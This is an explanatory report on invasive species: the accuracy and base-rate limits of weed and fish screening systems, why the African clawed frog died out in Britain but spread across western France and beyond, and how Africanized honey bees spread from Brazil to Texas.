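The system may also need fewer questions. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) found that five of them reproduced the full system's decision for 71 per cent of species. These included whether the plant was a weed elsewhere, whether it had weedy relatives, and whether people spread it by accident. A history as a weed was not the most decisive question, so the system has some ability to catch plants with no such history. But the study measured agreement with the full system's decisions, not with what the plants later did.

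AS-ISK is a similar tool for fish and other aquatic species. Assessors answer 49 basic questions and six about climate change, as *Risk Screening of the Non-Native Fish in the Jiulong River Basin* explains. Researchers often judge such tools by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invasive species scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

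In 2025 *Assessment of Fish Community Structure and Invasion Risk in Xinglin Bay, China* reported a high AUC of 0.958 for AS-ISK, but the study assessed only ten fish. It also used those fish to set the threshold between medium and high risk at 24.5, so the result is not an independent test. A 2026 study of 27 aquatic species, *The Impact of Significant Geographical Barriers on the Invasion Risk*, used a threshold of 32.75 on scores that included the climate questions. A fish with a given score could therefore count as high risk in one region and medium risk in another.

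### Why most flagged species are harmless

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when pests are rare. Suppose people want to import 10,000 species, 2 per cent of which would become pests, and a test is right 85 per cent of the time for both pests and harmless species. It would flag 170 of the 200 pests and 1,470 of the 9,800 harmless species. Only about 10 per cent of the 1,640 flagged species would be pests.

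The chance that a flagged species is a pest is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the proportion of imports that become pests, s is the proportion of pests that the test flags, and f is the proportion of harmless species that it flags. The table applies this formula to the test above and to the measured accuracy of the Australian system, counting plants held for further study as flagged.

| Imports that become pests | Flagged species that are pests, test right 85% of the time | Flagged species that are pests, Australian accuracy |
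|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 6% |
| 5.4% | 24% | 15% |
| 25% | 65% | 50% |

The middle row is close to the real rate for plants in Australia. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that 1,366 of the 25,360 foreign plants introduced there have become invasive and caused economic harm. The last row corresponds to Jeschke and Strayer's vertebrates if species that spread count as pests. An equally accurate screening test should therefore work better for animals than for plants.

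Lonsdale uses the base rate to explain a long-standing disagreement, in which one prominent ecologist called attempts to predict invasions futile while others reported tests with high accuracy. Both can be right, because when few imported plants become weeds, a test can recognise most weeds and still be wrong about most of the plants it flags. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung confirmed the problem for the Australian system, finding that a high-scoring plant's chance of being a weed depends heavily on the base rate, which is uncertain. The species used to develop the system also included a higher proportion of weeds than normal imports would.

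By the same arithmetic, a plant that the system accepts is unlikely to be a weed. If 5.4 per cent of plants are potential weeds and the system is as accurate as measured, less than 1 per cent of the plants it accepts will be weeds.

### What a missed invader costs

The usual reply to the base-rate problem is that missing an invader does far more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm deprives gardeners of one more shrub, while a missed invader may cost farmers and governments money every year for decades, because people rarely manage to eradicate an established one.

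In the example of 10,000 imports, the test flags nearly nine harmless species for every pest. Banning every flagged species is worthwhile if the damage from an average pest is more than nine times the benefit from an average harmless species. With Australia's base rate and measured accuracy, the break-even ratio is about six.

Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, compared these costs for Australia and found that screening had a net benefit under all reasonable assumptions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the programme would pay for itself in just over ten years and save up to $1.8 billion over 50 years.

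A rough calculation from the published figures supports the same conclusion. About 70 per cent of the 1,366 harmful plants came through the ornamental trade, and these do a little over $2 billion of damage a year, or roughly $2 million per species. *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006) puts the market for imported ornamental plants at about $2.5 billion. If 70 per cent of all introduced plants were ornamental, that is about $140,000 per species. The damage per harmful species is therefore about 15 times the market value per introduced species, well above the six times needed to break even.

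The calculation leaves out the delay before a weed does damage, which makes a ban look better than it is. But a ban would also cost less than the value of the sales it stops, since most gardeners would buy a different plant.

*Weed risk assessment*, a critical review, disputes this reply, arguing that these systems are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates even when the costs and benefits are counted. That may be true where harmful plants are rarer or a banned crop would have been valuable. For ornamental plants in Australia, Keller and colleagues have the stronger case, particularly because they used low estimates of damage and high estimates of the plants' value.

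### Establishment and harm

Predicting that an organism will establish is different from predicting that it will do harm. Daehler and Virtue point out in *Likelihood and consequences* that the Australian system gives each plant a single score, without separating the likelihood of spread from its consequences. A garden plant that is almost certain to persist along roadsides without causing any trouble could therefore receive the same score as one that is unlikely to spread but would choke rivers if it did.

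Some traits may help predict harm in particular groups. David Lodge, one of the biologists who studied Australia's programme, suggested that snails and clams that produce more young are likely to do more damage. *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006) describes a proposal to combine this with an assessment of where each species would thrive.

Even a good assessment of a species can be wrong about a particular population. *The impacts of biological invasions*, a December 2025 review, warns that populations of the same species can differ in ways that species-level screening overlooks. Some populations go undetected until they begin to grow exponentially.

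People are more likely to fund the removal of a destructive species than of a harmless one, so doing harm does not make an organism permanent.

### Recent tests of the forecasts

Pabst and colleagues tested their mosquito model by leaving out one species at a time, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the missing one. They used 26 traits and the 169 species with enough data, of which 46 had travelled beyond their native range and 29 had established there. The AUC was between 0.78 and 0.85, which means the model correctly ranked a species that had travelled or established above one that had not about four times in five.

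That is a respectable result, but the test of establishment was easier than it appears. The model compared the 29 established species with all the others, including 123 that had no recorded introduction, so its performance could partly reflect differences between mosquitoes that travel and those that don't. A stricter test would compare the 29 only with the 17 that were introduced but failed to establish, though 17 failures are very few to learn from.

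Peyton and colleagues checked a forecast from 2013, when experts reviewed 591 species that had not established in Britain and listed 92 that they thought could arrive within ten years, establish and harm wildlife. By the end of 2022, 31 had arrived, including nine of the top ten but only about a quarter of those ranked below thirtieth. Species that had turned up in Britain before had a 52 per cent chance of arriving, compared with 23 per cent for the rest. Some of that difference may be because people were already looking out for them.

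Another 112 species arrived that were not on the list, so the experts had foreseen 22 per cent of all arrivals. That figure somewhat understates their accuracy, because they were listing only harmful species. Peyton and colleagues think that 24 of the 112 may be harmful and are unsure about 22 more. On that basis, the experts foresaw between 40 and 56 per cent of the harmful arrivals. *Multiple introductions of invasive alien species on a Mediterranean Island* (Martinou, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar exercise in Cyprus did about as well, predicting 10 of the 26 invasive species that reached the island in under ten years.

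The British experts were better at predicting arrival than establishment. Nine of the 31 species are now established, and another three or four (the paper gives both numbers) established before people eradicated them. None of the ten vertebrates that arrived has established, although they include raccoons, striped skunks, coatis and snapping turtles.

Five of those ten are mammals, and Jeschke found that 79 per cent of mammal introductions succeed. The difference is probably due to how the animals arrived, since a skunk that escapes from its owner is usually alone, whereas many of the mammals in the historical records came in groups that somebody wanted to keep alive. Snapping turtles can live for decades, so ten years is also a short time in which to judge them.

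## Why did the African clawed frog die out in Britain but spread in France?

The African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, lived wild in Wales for about half a century and then disappeared. In western France the same species occupies more than 4,800 square kilometres and is still spreading. The comparison is a rough natural experiment on place, weather and human response, because the species is the same but the founders, the climate and the number of ponds all differed. The most likely explanation is that the British frogs stayed in a few ponds, where one severe winter could affect nearly all of them. The French frogs had spread through a dense network of ponds before anyone officially recorded them.

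### From pregnancy tests to pet shops

The frog comes from southern Africa and spends nearly all its life in water. In the 1930s researchers found that a female injected with a pregnant woman's urine would lay eggs, within 18 hours according to Asimov Press. Earlier tests used mice and rabbits, which technicians had to kill and dissect. A laboratory could reuse a frog, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Doctors Used to Use Live African Frogs as Pregnancy Tests* explains, and keep it in an ordinary aquarium.

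A government fish hatchery near Cape Town was the Western Cape's only official supplier of the frogs until 1974. *Quantification of the trade in Xenopus laevis from South Africa* (Weldon, De Villiers and Du Preez, 2007) reports that the hatchery sold 343,588 frogs in the 23 years for which sales records were found. Most went to South African institutions, and figures from eleven years suggest that just under a fifth went abroad.

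Chemical tests replaced the frog in pregnancy testing in the 1960s, but by then biologists were using it for research. Between 1998 and 2004, private suppliers exported another 71,516 wild-caught frogs to 132 facilities in 30 countries. France bought the most, 20,435.

The pet trade is now far larger. Measey's *Where do African clawed frogs come from* (2017) counted 1.83 million live clawed frogs entering the United States between late 1999 and mid-2015, more than 99 per cent of them for the pet trade. Three-quarters came from Hong Kong. An earlier review that Measey cites documented only 86,000 exports from Africa over about twice as many years.

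Even so, most known wild populations go back to the older and smaller trade. One reason may be that about 15 years seem to pass between the arrival of traded frogs and the establishment or discovery of a wild population. Some populations founded by pets may therefore still be undiscovered. Most pet frogs are also albinos, which herons may see more easily. Albinos can still form wild populations, and Measey (2019) describes one in China made up entirely of them.

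### How the frogs got out

Nobody knows how most of the populations began, because people usually found the frogs years later. The plausible accounts often involve someone getting rid of unwanted animals. *Study on Invasive Alien Species* (Scalera, Rabitsch and colleagues, 2021), a risk assessment for the European Union, gives several examples. Animal-rights activists released frogs near Hamburg in 1991. Some American schools dumped their frogs when a new law banned keeping them and made no provision for existing owners. One account traces the frogs in Lincolnshire to a pet shop that closed in the 1990s, but the pet trade's representatives say there is no good evidence that the shop ever stocked them.

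Many releases failed. Frogs introduced in Kent in 1955 did not establish a population, nor did the frogs that produced tadpoles found near Utrecht in 1979. In Barcelona, people found about 30 tadpoles in 2007 and six more frogs the next year, removed them all, and have found no population since.

A 2012 global review estimated that populations went undetected for 2 to 25 years. It found that introductions had continued for half a century and that invasions were under way on four continents. Some populations had already died out, but none of the remaining ones seemed to be declining.

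The frog is easy to overlook. Males call underwater, so people walking past a pond don't hear them, and females scatter their eggs in small batches that are hard to find. A population can probably go unnoticed for more than 25 years. Biologists first found the frog in Portugal in 2006, but it may have arrived in 1979.

### Two small populations in Britain

African clawed frogs were first seen in the Alun valley, near Bridgend in south Wales, in 1966, and were breeding there by the 1970s. The authorities did nothing about them for decades. Biologists studied the frogs and marked roughly 2,000 of them between 1981 and 2010, as Tinsley, Stott and colleagues (2015) recount in *Extinction of an introduced warm-climate alien species, Xenopus laevis*.

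The river was a poor habitat because it dries up in droughts and floods after heavy rain. People also filled in some of the ponds beside it, and frog numbers there fell from the late 1980s. In 1994 the biologists found many more frogs in a stone-built cattle pond at Croescwtta farm, about 400 metres uphill. The pond covered only 110 square metres, but by 2008 it held more than 400 frogs. They hardly ever left it. Between 1999 and 2010 the biologists recorded 2,386 captures of marked frogs in the pond and never caught one of those frogs anywhere else.

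The Lincolnshire frogs were noticed in 2000, when anglers began catching them at a police fishing pond near Scunthorpe. The frogs also lived in a deep ditch beside the pond and in shallow pools on the site of a former steelworks. The government's conservation agency began removing them in 2003.

Trappers took 456 frogs from the ditch in 2003 and 421 in 2004, but only 11 in each of 2008 and 2009. They began trapping at the steelworks site only in 2009, when they removed 768 frogs in 17 days of work. They were still catching more than 50 on each visit when the season ended.

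Tinsley and colleagues went back in 2010 expecting several hundred frogs in each area. They caught one in Wales in May and one in Lincolnshire in June. They ran 2,707 trap-sessions (one trap set for a day or a night) over 2010 and 2011 but caught no others. Later checks, up to 2014, found no more.

### Winter, deep water and traps

The winter of 2009–10 was the coldest in England and Wales for 30 years, and it was also dry. Ponds were low when they froze, so the ice reached closer to the bottom. A clawed frog can normally escape frost by burrowing into mud, but mud beneath thick ice may contain no oxygen. Tinsley and colleagues think the cold and lack of oxygen together killed the frogs.

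December 2010 was even colder, the coldest December in 120 years, but it can't have been the main cause because nearly all the frogs had already gone by June. It may have killed a few that the traps had missed.

Comparing the three main sites helps to separate the effects of weather, habitat and trapping.

| Site | Removal before 2010 | Winter shelter | Last count before the winter | Caught in 2010 |
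|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croescwtta pond, Wales | None | Shallow water over deep mud | More than 400 frogs (2008) | 1 |
| Steelworks site, Lincolnshire | One season | Shallow pools | 768 removed (2009) | 0 |
| Ditch, Lincolnshire | Seven years | Water more than 3 metres deep | 11 removed (2009) | 1 |

The best evidence that the frogs could disappear without trapping comes from Wales, where the eradication programme began only in 2010, when almost no frogs were left. The timing of the disappearance is clearest at the Lincolnshire steelworks, where 655 trap-sessions caught 768 frogs in 2009 and 620 caught none in 2010. It is less certain in Wales, where the last large catch was in July 2008, so something else could have killed the frogs in the following 22 months. Mink are one possibility, but they would have had to find an isolated pond and eat nearly every frog in it. There were no mink at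 the Lincolnshire sites.

The evidence that weather wiped out the British frogs is circumstantial but fairly strong. Two populations more than 300 kilometres apart collapsed at about the same time, and the survivor from each was in good condition, with no sign of disease or starvation. Native frogs, toads and newts remained abundant in both places.

In the ditch, trapping had cut the annual catch by about 98 per cent before the cold came. This probably mattered, because the ditch had the deepest water and crevices where frogs could shelter. Without the trapping, hundreds of frogs might have entered the winter there, and enough might have survived to recolonise the other ponds. Trapping would have needed more seasons at the steelworks if the cold had not come.

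A third British population, on the Isle of Wight, began with a release in 1962. It had fewer than 100 adults in the early 1980s and had probably died out by the end of that decade. Native newts may have contributed by reducing the number of tadpoles that survived.

### Across the ponds of western France

The main French population began at Bouillé-Saint-Paul, a village in the Deux-Sèvres department, where a private breeding centre supplied frogs to the national research agency. The centre closed in the mid-1980s and someone apparently released its stock, according to France's national strategy for invasive amphibians, *Stratégie nationale de gestion des amphibiens exotiques envahissants* (Kouyoumdjian and Labadesse, 2025). *Statut du Xénope lisse en Pays de la Loire* (Secondi, 2024) dates the introduction to about 1980. The first official report came in 1998, so detection probably took 13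 to 18 years.

The frogs spread along streams and by walking overland, probably in wet weather. Kouyoumdjian and Labadesse report that frogs moved several hundred metres between ponds, and sometimes more than two kilometres within a few weeks. Frogs at the edge of the range travel farther and more often than those in the middle. They use almost any still water, including cattle ponds and sewage lagoons.

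Pagano, Harmange and colleagues found in *Invasion dynamics of the alien amphibian Xenopus laevis in France* that the front is advancing by 1.2 kilometres a year. The front is now so long that even this slow advance adds a large area. A circle of 4,800 square kilometres has a radius of 39 kilometres, so extending it by 1.2 kilometres all the way round adds nearly 300 square kilometres. Pagano and colleagues estimate that the predicted range grows by about 400 square kilometres a year, which is plausible because a real front is more irregular than a circle.

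Longer survival does not explain why the frogs spread in France. About 42 per cent of adults there survive from one year to the next, whereas 86 per cent of a group of young frogs at Croescwtta, in Wales, were still alive after 56 weeks. The French figure may be too low, because frogs that leave a study pond can be mistaken for dead ones, but the gap is so large that the Welsh frogs were probably not struggling in ordinary years.

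The British populations had too few young frogs and too few new ponds to colonise. In the Alun valley, a new generation survived in only about 4 years out of 20. Tadpoles died when pools dried out, and adults ate many of them. The water at Croescwtta was below 10°C for more than six months of the year, which may also have discouraged the adults from travelling. In France, the frogs breed from March to October in a landscape full of ponds, and Secondi's simulations suggest that the density of ponds affects the speed of spread more than the land between them does. If a hard winter kills the frogs in shallow ponds, frogs from deeper ponds nearby can recolonise them.

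The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody seems to know how many frogs founded any of these populations, so a larger release could partly explain the spread in France. The frogs also differed between the two countries. Scalera and colleagues cite genetic studies showing that the French frogs descend from two distinct South African lineages, and interbreeding between them may have widened the range of conditions the frogs can tolerate.

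Britain's climate may stop protecting it from the frog. Ihlow, Courant and colleagues (2016), in *Impacts of Climate Change on the Global Invasion Potential*, predict that climate change could help the frog invade or spread in both France and Great Britain.

Nobody is trying to control the main French population. Secondi concludes that France will have to live with the frog, and recommends sealing off the most productive breeding sites, such as sewage lagoons, and managing ponds so that native animals can coexist with it. The population counts as permanent under the definition used here, but that judgement rests on the cost of eradication, since nobody has tried to clear the whole range.

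### Portugal: a long lag and a small range

Portugal shows that a long detection lag does not always make removal hopeless. The frogs may have lived there unnoticed for 27 years, but the first reports placed them in only two streams in Oeiras, near Lisbon. The removal programme has run since 2010, according to CE3C, a research centre that takes part in it, so the response lag was about four years from the first find.

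In November 2023 Rebelo (2023), a biologist on the programme, called it "quite successful" and spoke of presenting results "before we lose our study species". The French strategy also describes the population as well on the way to eradication. Neither reports complete eradication. The neighbouring municipality of Sintra recently joined the programme, so it may now cover more than the original two streams.

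French managers have had mixed results even at small sites. In Toulouse, 40 frogs turned up in 2018 in a storm basin at the national space centre. Workers only partly drained the basin in 2019, and some frogs survived. They drained it fully in 2024, but surveys then found frogs in two more basins nearby. Near Lille, trappers took 206 frogs from a village pond in 2020, until they could catch no more. Two years later, they lowered the water and caught another 22.

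### Belgium: fast spread or late discovery?

In 2022 people found clawed frogs in three breeding pools in Flanders, near the French border. By 2025 the species occupied more than 100 square kilometres of the Douve and Lys valleys (Segal 2026, *Recommendation in the spotlight*). Taken at face value, these figures suggest a very rapid invasion.

They are possible. A circle of 100 square kilometres has a radius of 5.6 kilometres, so frogs spreading from a single point would have had to advance about 1.9 kilometres a year. The French front moves at about two-thirds of that speed, and frogs can travel faster along streams.

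But the frogs were almost certainly in the area before 2022. Scalera and colleagues list single animals from Ploegsteert, on the Walloon side of the border, in 2006 and 2016. The first was an albino and may have been a discarded pet. The French discovery near Lille followed in 2018. Kouyoumdjian and Labadesse think those frogs and the Belgian ones very probably belong to one expanding population. At the French rate, frogs would need nearly five years to spread 5.6 kilometres from a single point, so the spread would have begun by about 2020 at the latest.

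The best evidence for recent spread is that a survey for environmental DNA, the genetic traces animals leave in water, found no population on the Flemish side in 2021. Unless the survey missed them, the frogs may have reached Flanders only shortly before people found them there, though they could have been breeding for years in Wallonia or France. The mapped area also tends to grow after a discovery because more people are looking. Late discovery therefore probably explains much of the apparent growth, along with some real spread into Flanders.

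The distinction affects what managers should do. If the frogs had really spread from three pools in three years, their speed would be the main problem. If they were already scattered, clearing the known pools would not be enough, because frogs from undiscovered pools would move back in. Something like this has happened in Wallonia, where barriers and pond draining gave good results at first, but frogs then returned along the connected stream. IUCN SOS's *Protecting native amphibians in Wallonia (Belgium)* reports this in its description of a control project for 2026 and 2027. Segal still thinks rapid control could limit the invasion, since the number of known breeding pools remains fairly small.

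### Chile and California

The frog has also done well under similar conditions in Chile, as expected if connected water and mild winters explain the French invasion. The Chilean population probably began with a release near Santiago in 1973, and Measey gives its range as 21,200 square kilometres. People carried frogs to new places, so the size of the range does not show how fast the frogs spread by themselves. Scalera and colleagues also cite genetic work that suggests few introductions and few founders. An invasion therefore does not seem to require a very large release, so release size alone is less likely to explain the difference between Britain and France.

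California's frogs help to separate the effects of isolation and cold. An isolated population lived in Lily Pond, in San Francisco's Golden Gate Park, where the winters are much milder than in Lincolnshire. Trappers removed many thousands of frogs, but the eradication programme was still running in 2013, so isolation alone had not made the population die out. Around San Diego, biologists reported a decline in the early 1990s, but Tinsley and colleagues kept finding frogs at the same sites over the next ten years.

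Climate maps alone don't reliably predict where the frog can live. One model that Scalera and colleagues describe classed Sicily as unsuitable, although the frog is established there. The model probably failed because its map showed too few bodies of water. The albino frogs in China also lived outside the area a global model had predicted, according to Stellenbosch University.

### Did the frog spread chytrid fungus?

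The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of amphibians and has contributed to widespread extinctions. Clawed frogs often carry it without becoming ill. Museum specimens show that frogs in the Western Cape had it by the late 1930s, just as large exports from the region began. Some researchers therefore proposed that the frog trade had carried the fungus out of Africa and started the global epidemic, though later genetic evidence points to a more complicated history.

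The trade can move the fungus. Tinsley, Coxhead and colleagues (2015), in *Chytrid fungus infections in laboratory and introduced Xenopus laevis populations*, tested frogs from 27 British laboratories and found the fungus in 24 of the laboratories, but in only 7 per cent of the animals. Measey cites a study of frogs shipped from Hong Kong to the United States in which the animals had light infections but their water contained very high densities of the fungus's spores. Pouring such water into a drain could release the fungus even if no frogs escaped.

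There is much less evidence that escaped frogs have infected native ones. Britain should have been a good place to find such evidence, because cold weakens the frogs' defences. In the laboratory, all 22 frogs kept at 10°C carried the fungus, compared with 1 of 35 kept at 20°C. At Croescwtta, 84 per cent of the frogs were infected in April 2008, about when native amphibians gather in ponds to breed.

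Tinsley and colleagues tested 174 native frogs, toads and newts for the fungus in Wales and Lincolnshire, before and after the clawed frogs disappeared. Only one was infected, a young toad found two kilometres from the infected pond. People had released animals rescued from building projects at that site, and the toad had probably arrived with them. None of the 55 native animals from places shared with infected clawed frogs had the fungus.

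That is reassuring but not conclusive. If 2 per cent of the native animals at the shared sites had been infected, a sample of 55 would have included no infected animals about a third of the time. A very deadly infection could also have left few living carriers to test, though the native species were still abundant.

In Chile, wild clawed frogs carry the fungus, and researchers suspect that it is causing declines in native amphibians. But a study that Tinsley and colleagues cite reported no declines where native species lived alongside clawed frogs. Scalera and colleagues concluded in 2021 that there was still no evidence that the frog harmed native amphibians by passing on disease.

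The frog shows how harm could outlast an introduced animal, although no such harm has been proven in this case. A parasitic flatworm that lives only on clawed frogs came to Wales with them and survived there for about 50 years, but it had no other host when the last frog died. The chytrid fungus can infect many kinds of amphibian, so if it had become established in the native newts, it could have remained in Britain after the clawed frogs were gone.

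## Could the spread of Africanized bees have been stopped?

The best chance to stop the Africanized honey bee was in 1957, in the first months after it escaped from an apiary in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The bees' keepers knew about the escape early on, whereas the clawed frogs in western France probably went unreported for more than a decade. But the escaped bees could breed with the European honey bees already living across the Americas, so there was soon no separate population to remove. Descendants of the escaped bees had reached Texas by 1990.

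### The escape and the gifts

The Americas had no honey bees until European colonists brought them, and the European bees produced little honey in the tropics. *Introduzir abelhas e estabelecer novas relações* (Scarpitta, 2025), a history of the bees' arrival, reports that hives in São Paulo averaged about 3 kilograms of honey each in 1920 and no more in the early 1930s. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr went to Africa to collect queens of *Apis mellifera scutellata*, a subspecies from the south and east of the continent. He knew these bees defended their nests fiercely, but he hoped to breed a gentler strain that would still produce plenty of honey.

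In the usual account, Kerr's team fitted the hives with queen excluders, grids that let worker bees through but hold back the larger queen. A colony cannot found a new nest without a queen, so the grids kept the colonies from leaving. In 1957 somebody removed them, and 26 colonies swarmed. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Killer Bees Invade the United States* blames a careless beekeeper, while Tew's *Africanized Honey Bees* (1987) says the reasons were not fully understood. In an interview published in Coelho's *Warwick Kerr* (2005), Kerr attributed it to handling errors.

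The other numbers vary by source. *The African Honey Bee* (Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and Smith, 2004), a review of the invasion, reports that 46 of 132 queens from Pretoria survived the move to Brazil, along with one of six from Tanganyika. Kerr remembered 50 from South Africa and one from Tanzania. According to EBSCO, he collected 173 queens and used 35 of the survivors. In 1965 Time's *Danger from the African Queens* put the number imported at 20, and a later Time article said that eleven queens had escaped. The most credible figure for the escape is 26 because Kerr gave it himself.

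However, people also handed the bees out. In *Africanized Bees*, Moore, Wilson and Skinner (2015) reject the story of a purely accidental release, citing a 1967 paper by Kerr. According to their summary, Kerr reared African queens, inseminated them with sperm from Italian drones (male bees) and distributed them to beekeepers in southern Brazil. Schneider and colleagues agree that distributing queens helped to establish the African population.

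Both versions can be true, and the escape alone could have started the invasion. An African colony in the American tropics can multiply into as many as 16 colonies in a year. At that rate, 26 colonies become 260 in about ten months, so giving away ten times as many queens as escaped would have advanced the invasion by less than a year. The 26 swarms were also a fairly large release under the establishment formula.

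The gifts of African queens to beekeepers do more than the escape to explain why nobody could have recovered all the bees. Even if searchers had found every escaped swarm near the apiary, beekeepers elsewhere would still have had their queens, and many wanted to keep them.

### How African bees replaced European ones

The African bees' main advantage was fast reproduction. A honey-bee colony reproduces by swarming, in which a queen leaves with some of the workers to found a new nest and the remaining workers rear another queen. Schneider and colleagues report that African colonies use two to four times as much of their comb for rearing young as European colonies do. They also compare the African bees' 16-fold yearly increase with a maximum of three- to sixfold for wild European colonies. This comparison somewhat overstates the African bees' advantage, because the European figure comes from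 places with a real winter.

More African colonies meant more African drones, especially since African colonies produce proportionally more drones than European ones. African drones also move into European hives, where the workers feed them and may rear fewer drones of their own. A queen mates in flight with ten to twenty drones, so European queens in an invaded area mate mostly with African ones. Researchers have proposed other mating advantages, but according to Schneider and colleagues, only the advantage in numbers has been firmly demonstrated.

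When a colony replaces its queen, the workers rear several candidates, and the first to emerge kills rivals still in their cells. African queens take 14 days to develop and European queens 16, according to Ellis and Ellis, in *African Honey Bee, Africanized Honey Bee, Killer Bee, Apis mellifera scutellata Lepeletier*. Candidates with African fathers also tend to emerge early, so one of them is likely to take over the colony. She then mates mostly with African drones. If this happened at every replacement, the queen would be half African after the first, three-quarters after the second and seven-eighths after the third, even if no African swarm ever came near the hive.

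The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence on numbers. Most of the experiments used colonies with only two kinds of father, and the researchers told the daughters of each kind apart by colour. A normal colony has many fathers, and its workers may treat the candidates differently than workers did in the experiments.

African swarms can also take over European colonies. A small swarm settles on the outside of the hive, its workers gradually mix with the residents, and the African queen replaces the European one. Schneider and colleagues give yearly takeover rates of 5 per cent in Venezuela, 10 to 25 per cent in southern Arizona and 0 to 40 per cent in Mexico. At 20 per cent a year, half the European colonies in an area would be taken over in about three years.

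European bees made the spread easier. Because of them, the African bees largely avoided an Allee effect, the slower growth of a population when it is small or sparse. A young African queen in Brazil in 1958 could mate with European drones almost anywhere and produce fertile offspring. People also kept hives across the continent that African drones and swarms could take over.

### What the genes show

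Africanized bees must have spread mostly through swarms. More than 97 per cent of the wild colonies sampled in Brazil, Venezuela, Honduras and Mexico had African mitochondrial DNA, which a bee inherits only from its mother, so these colonies descended from African queens in an unbroken line of mothers and daughters. Biologists had first assumed that the invasion consisted mainly of African drones mating with European queens, but then most wild colonies would still have carried European mitochondrial DNA.

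Some bees that colonists had brought from Spain and North Africa also carried African mitochondrial DNA, which the early tests could not distinguish from the southern African type. Better tests later separated the two and confirmed that the southern African type was common.

Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula provides a useful comparison of before and after, because it had one of the world's densest populations of managed European bees when African bees arrived in the mid-1980s. Schneider and colleagues give these shares of each type of mitochondrial DNA:

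| Colonies | East European | West European | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the African bees arrived | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Beekeepers' hives, 1998 | 19% | 19% | 61% |
| Wild colonies, 1998 | 0% | 13% | 87% |

African drones caused part of the change in the beekeepers' hives. Of 312 hives tested in 1998, 219 had nuclear DNA (inherited from both parents) like that of African bees from Venezuela. About 35 per cent of those 219 still had European mitochondrial DNA (inherited only from the mother), so these colonies had begun with a European queen and been transformed by African drones. Only four of the 312 hives still resembled the original bees.

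*Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry* (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020) examined the edges of the invasion using the genomes of 313 bees from California and Argentina. African ancestry fell from 77 per cent in northern Argentina to less than 5 per cent about 900 kilometres further south. In California it fell from 42 per cent in the south to roughly zero at Davis, near Sacramento.

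These results qualify the older view that the invaders had stayed essentially African. Bees in southern California have mostly European ancestry, though the older view is a fair description of those in the tropics. *Admixture in Africanized honey bees (Apis mellifera) from Panamá to San Diego* found 94 per cent African ancestry in Panama, 90 per cent in Costa Rica and 79 per cent in Mexico.

The genomes do not show how many queens founded the population. Calfee and colleagues found high diversity within the African part of the genome and no sign that this diversity had fallen during the expansion. That is consistent with a wide distribution of queens, but also with the escape of 26 queens that had mated in Africa, since they could have carried sperm from several hundred drones.

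Interbreeding also makes the invasion very hard to reverse. Destroying an Africanized colony leaves its genes in every neighbouring colony whose queen mated with its drones, much as the genes of escaped farmed salmon can persist in wild ones. Calfee and colleagues found no stretch of African DNA that all the hybrids shared, so an eradication team would have to set a threshold of African ancestry for killing bees. A 1992 estimate put the number of Africanized nests at 50 to 100 million.

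### From Brazil to Texas

The bees spread through the tropics at roughly 300 to 500 kilometres a year. They had reached Panama by 1982 and crossed from Guatemala into Mexico in October 1986, according to Geo-Mexico (2011), a geography website. The first colony in the United States appeared at Hidalgo, Texas, in October 1990.

They then slowed down in most places. *Africanized Bees in North America*, a federal report, gives a rate of more than 600 kilometres a year in the south-western states, but this may be inflated because some bees may have entered Arizona directly from Mexico rather than spreading from Texas. By 2003 the bees had still not become established in the south-eastern states, and some researchers suspected that heavy rain was keeping them out, but they were in Florida by 2005.

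Winter is the most likely reason the invasion stalled. Calfee and colleagues place the midpoint of the change from African to European ancestry at 32.7° north in California and 32.3° south in Argentina. These midpoints are about equally far from the equator, even though the northern bees had travelled more than five times as far from Brazil. If lack of time had stopped the bees, they should have travelled similar distances in both directions. No single climate measurement predicted ancestry as well as latitude did, so it is unclear which feature of winter matters most.

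The habits that speed up the bees' reproduction in the tropics probably make it harder for them to survive the cold. The bees collect pollen to feed more young and store less honey, which a colony needs to keep warm through the winter. Most of Kerr's queens came from Pretoria, which Michener describes in *Social Insects in the Tropics* as high and cool in winter. That may help explain why the bees could live far outside the tropics.

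Samuel McGregor, who ran bee research at the US Department of Agriculture, foresaw much of this in the 1960s. He told Time that the bees would probably reach the United States, die in the long northern winters and thrive in California and most of the south-east. He expected them in Panama within a few years, but they took until about 1982. His forecast gave the authorities decades of warning, but they had no method of stopping the bees.

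### Attempts to stop them

Brazil lost its best chance to stop the bees by responding slowly. Moore and colleagues say that people in Brazil and Argentina quickly recognised the spread, yet serious countermeasures seem to have begun only in the mid-1960s. The agriculture ministry ordered the extermination of all African bees, but Time reported that it never enforced the order and offered beekeepers no compensation. Many beekeepers did nothing because they had noticed that the new bees produced more honey.

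Searching for the escaped swarms in 1957 would have been difficult too. African and European bees look almost the same, and scientists did not use body measurements to tell them apart in South America until 1978, so searchers would have had to destroy every wild honey-bee colony within reach of the apiary. That might have worked in the first few months, if nobody had yet given queens away. After a year or two of growth and interbreeding, it would have meant killing the honey bees of a whole region, including those in beekeepers' hives.

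Kerr tried to breed the aggression out instead. In 1965 and 1966, his team reared 25,000 virgin queens from 20 gentle Italian queens and put them into small colonies. He thought the colonies had accepted about 18,000 of them. Drones hatch from unfertilised eggs and have no father, so an Italian queen produces purely Italian drones whatever kind of drone she mates with. Kerr planned for thousands of these Italian drones to compete with African drones for mates.

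Kerr credited the campaign with making the bees less aggressive, but it could hardly have reversed the invasion. If the 26 escaped colonies had only tripled each year, there would have been about 170,000 by 1965. Beekeepers also lost interest in the Italian bees, which by Kerr's account made only a third to a half as much honey as the Africanized bees.

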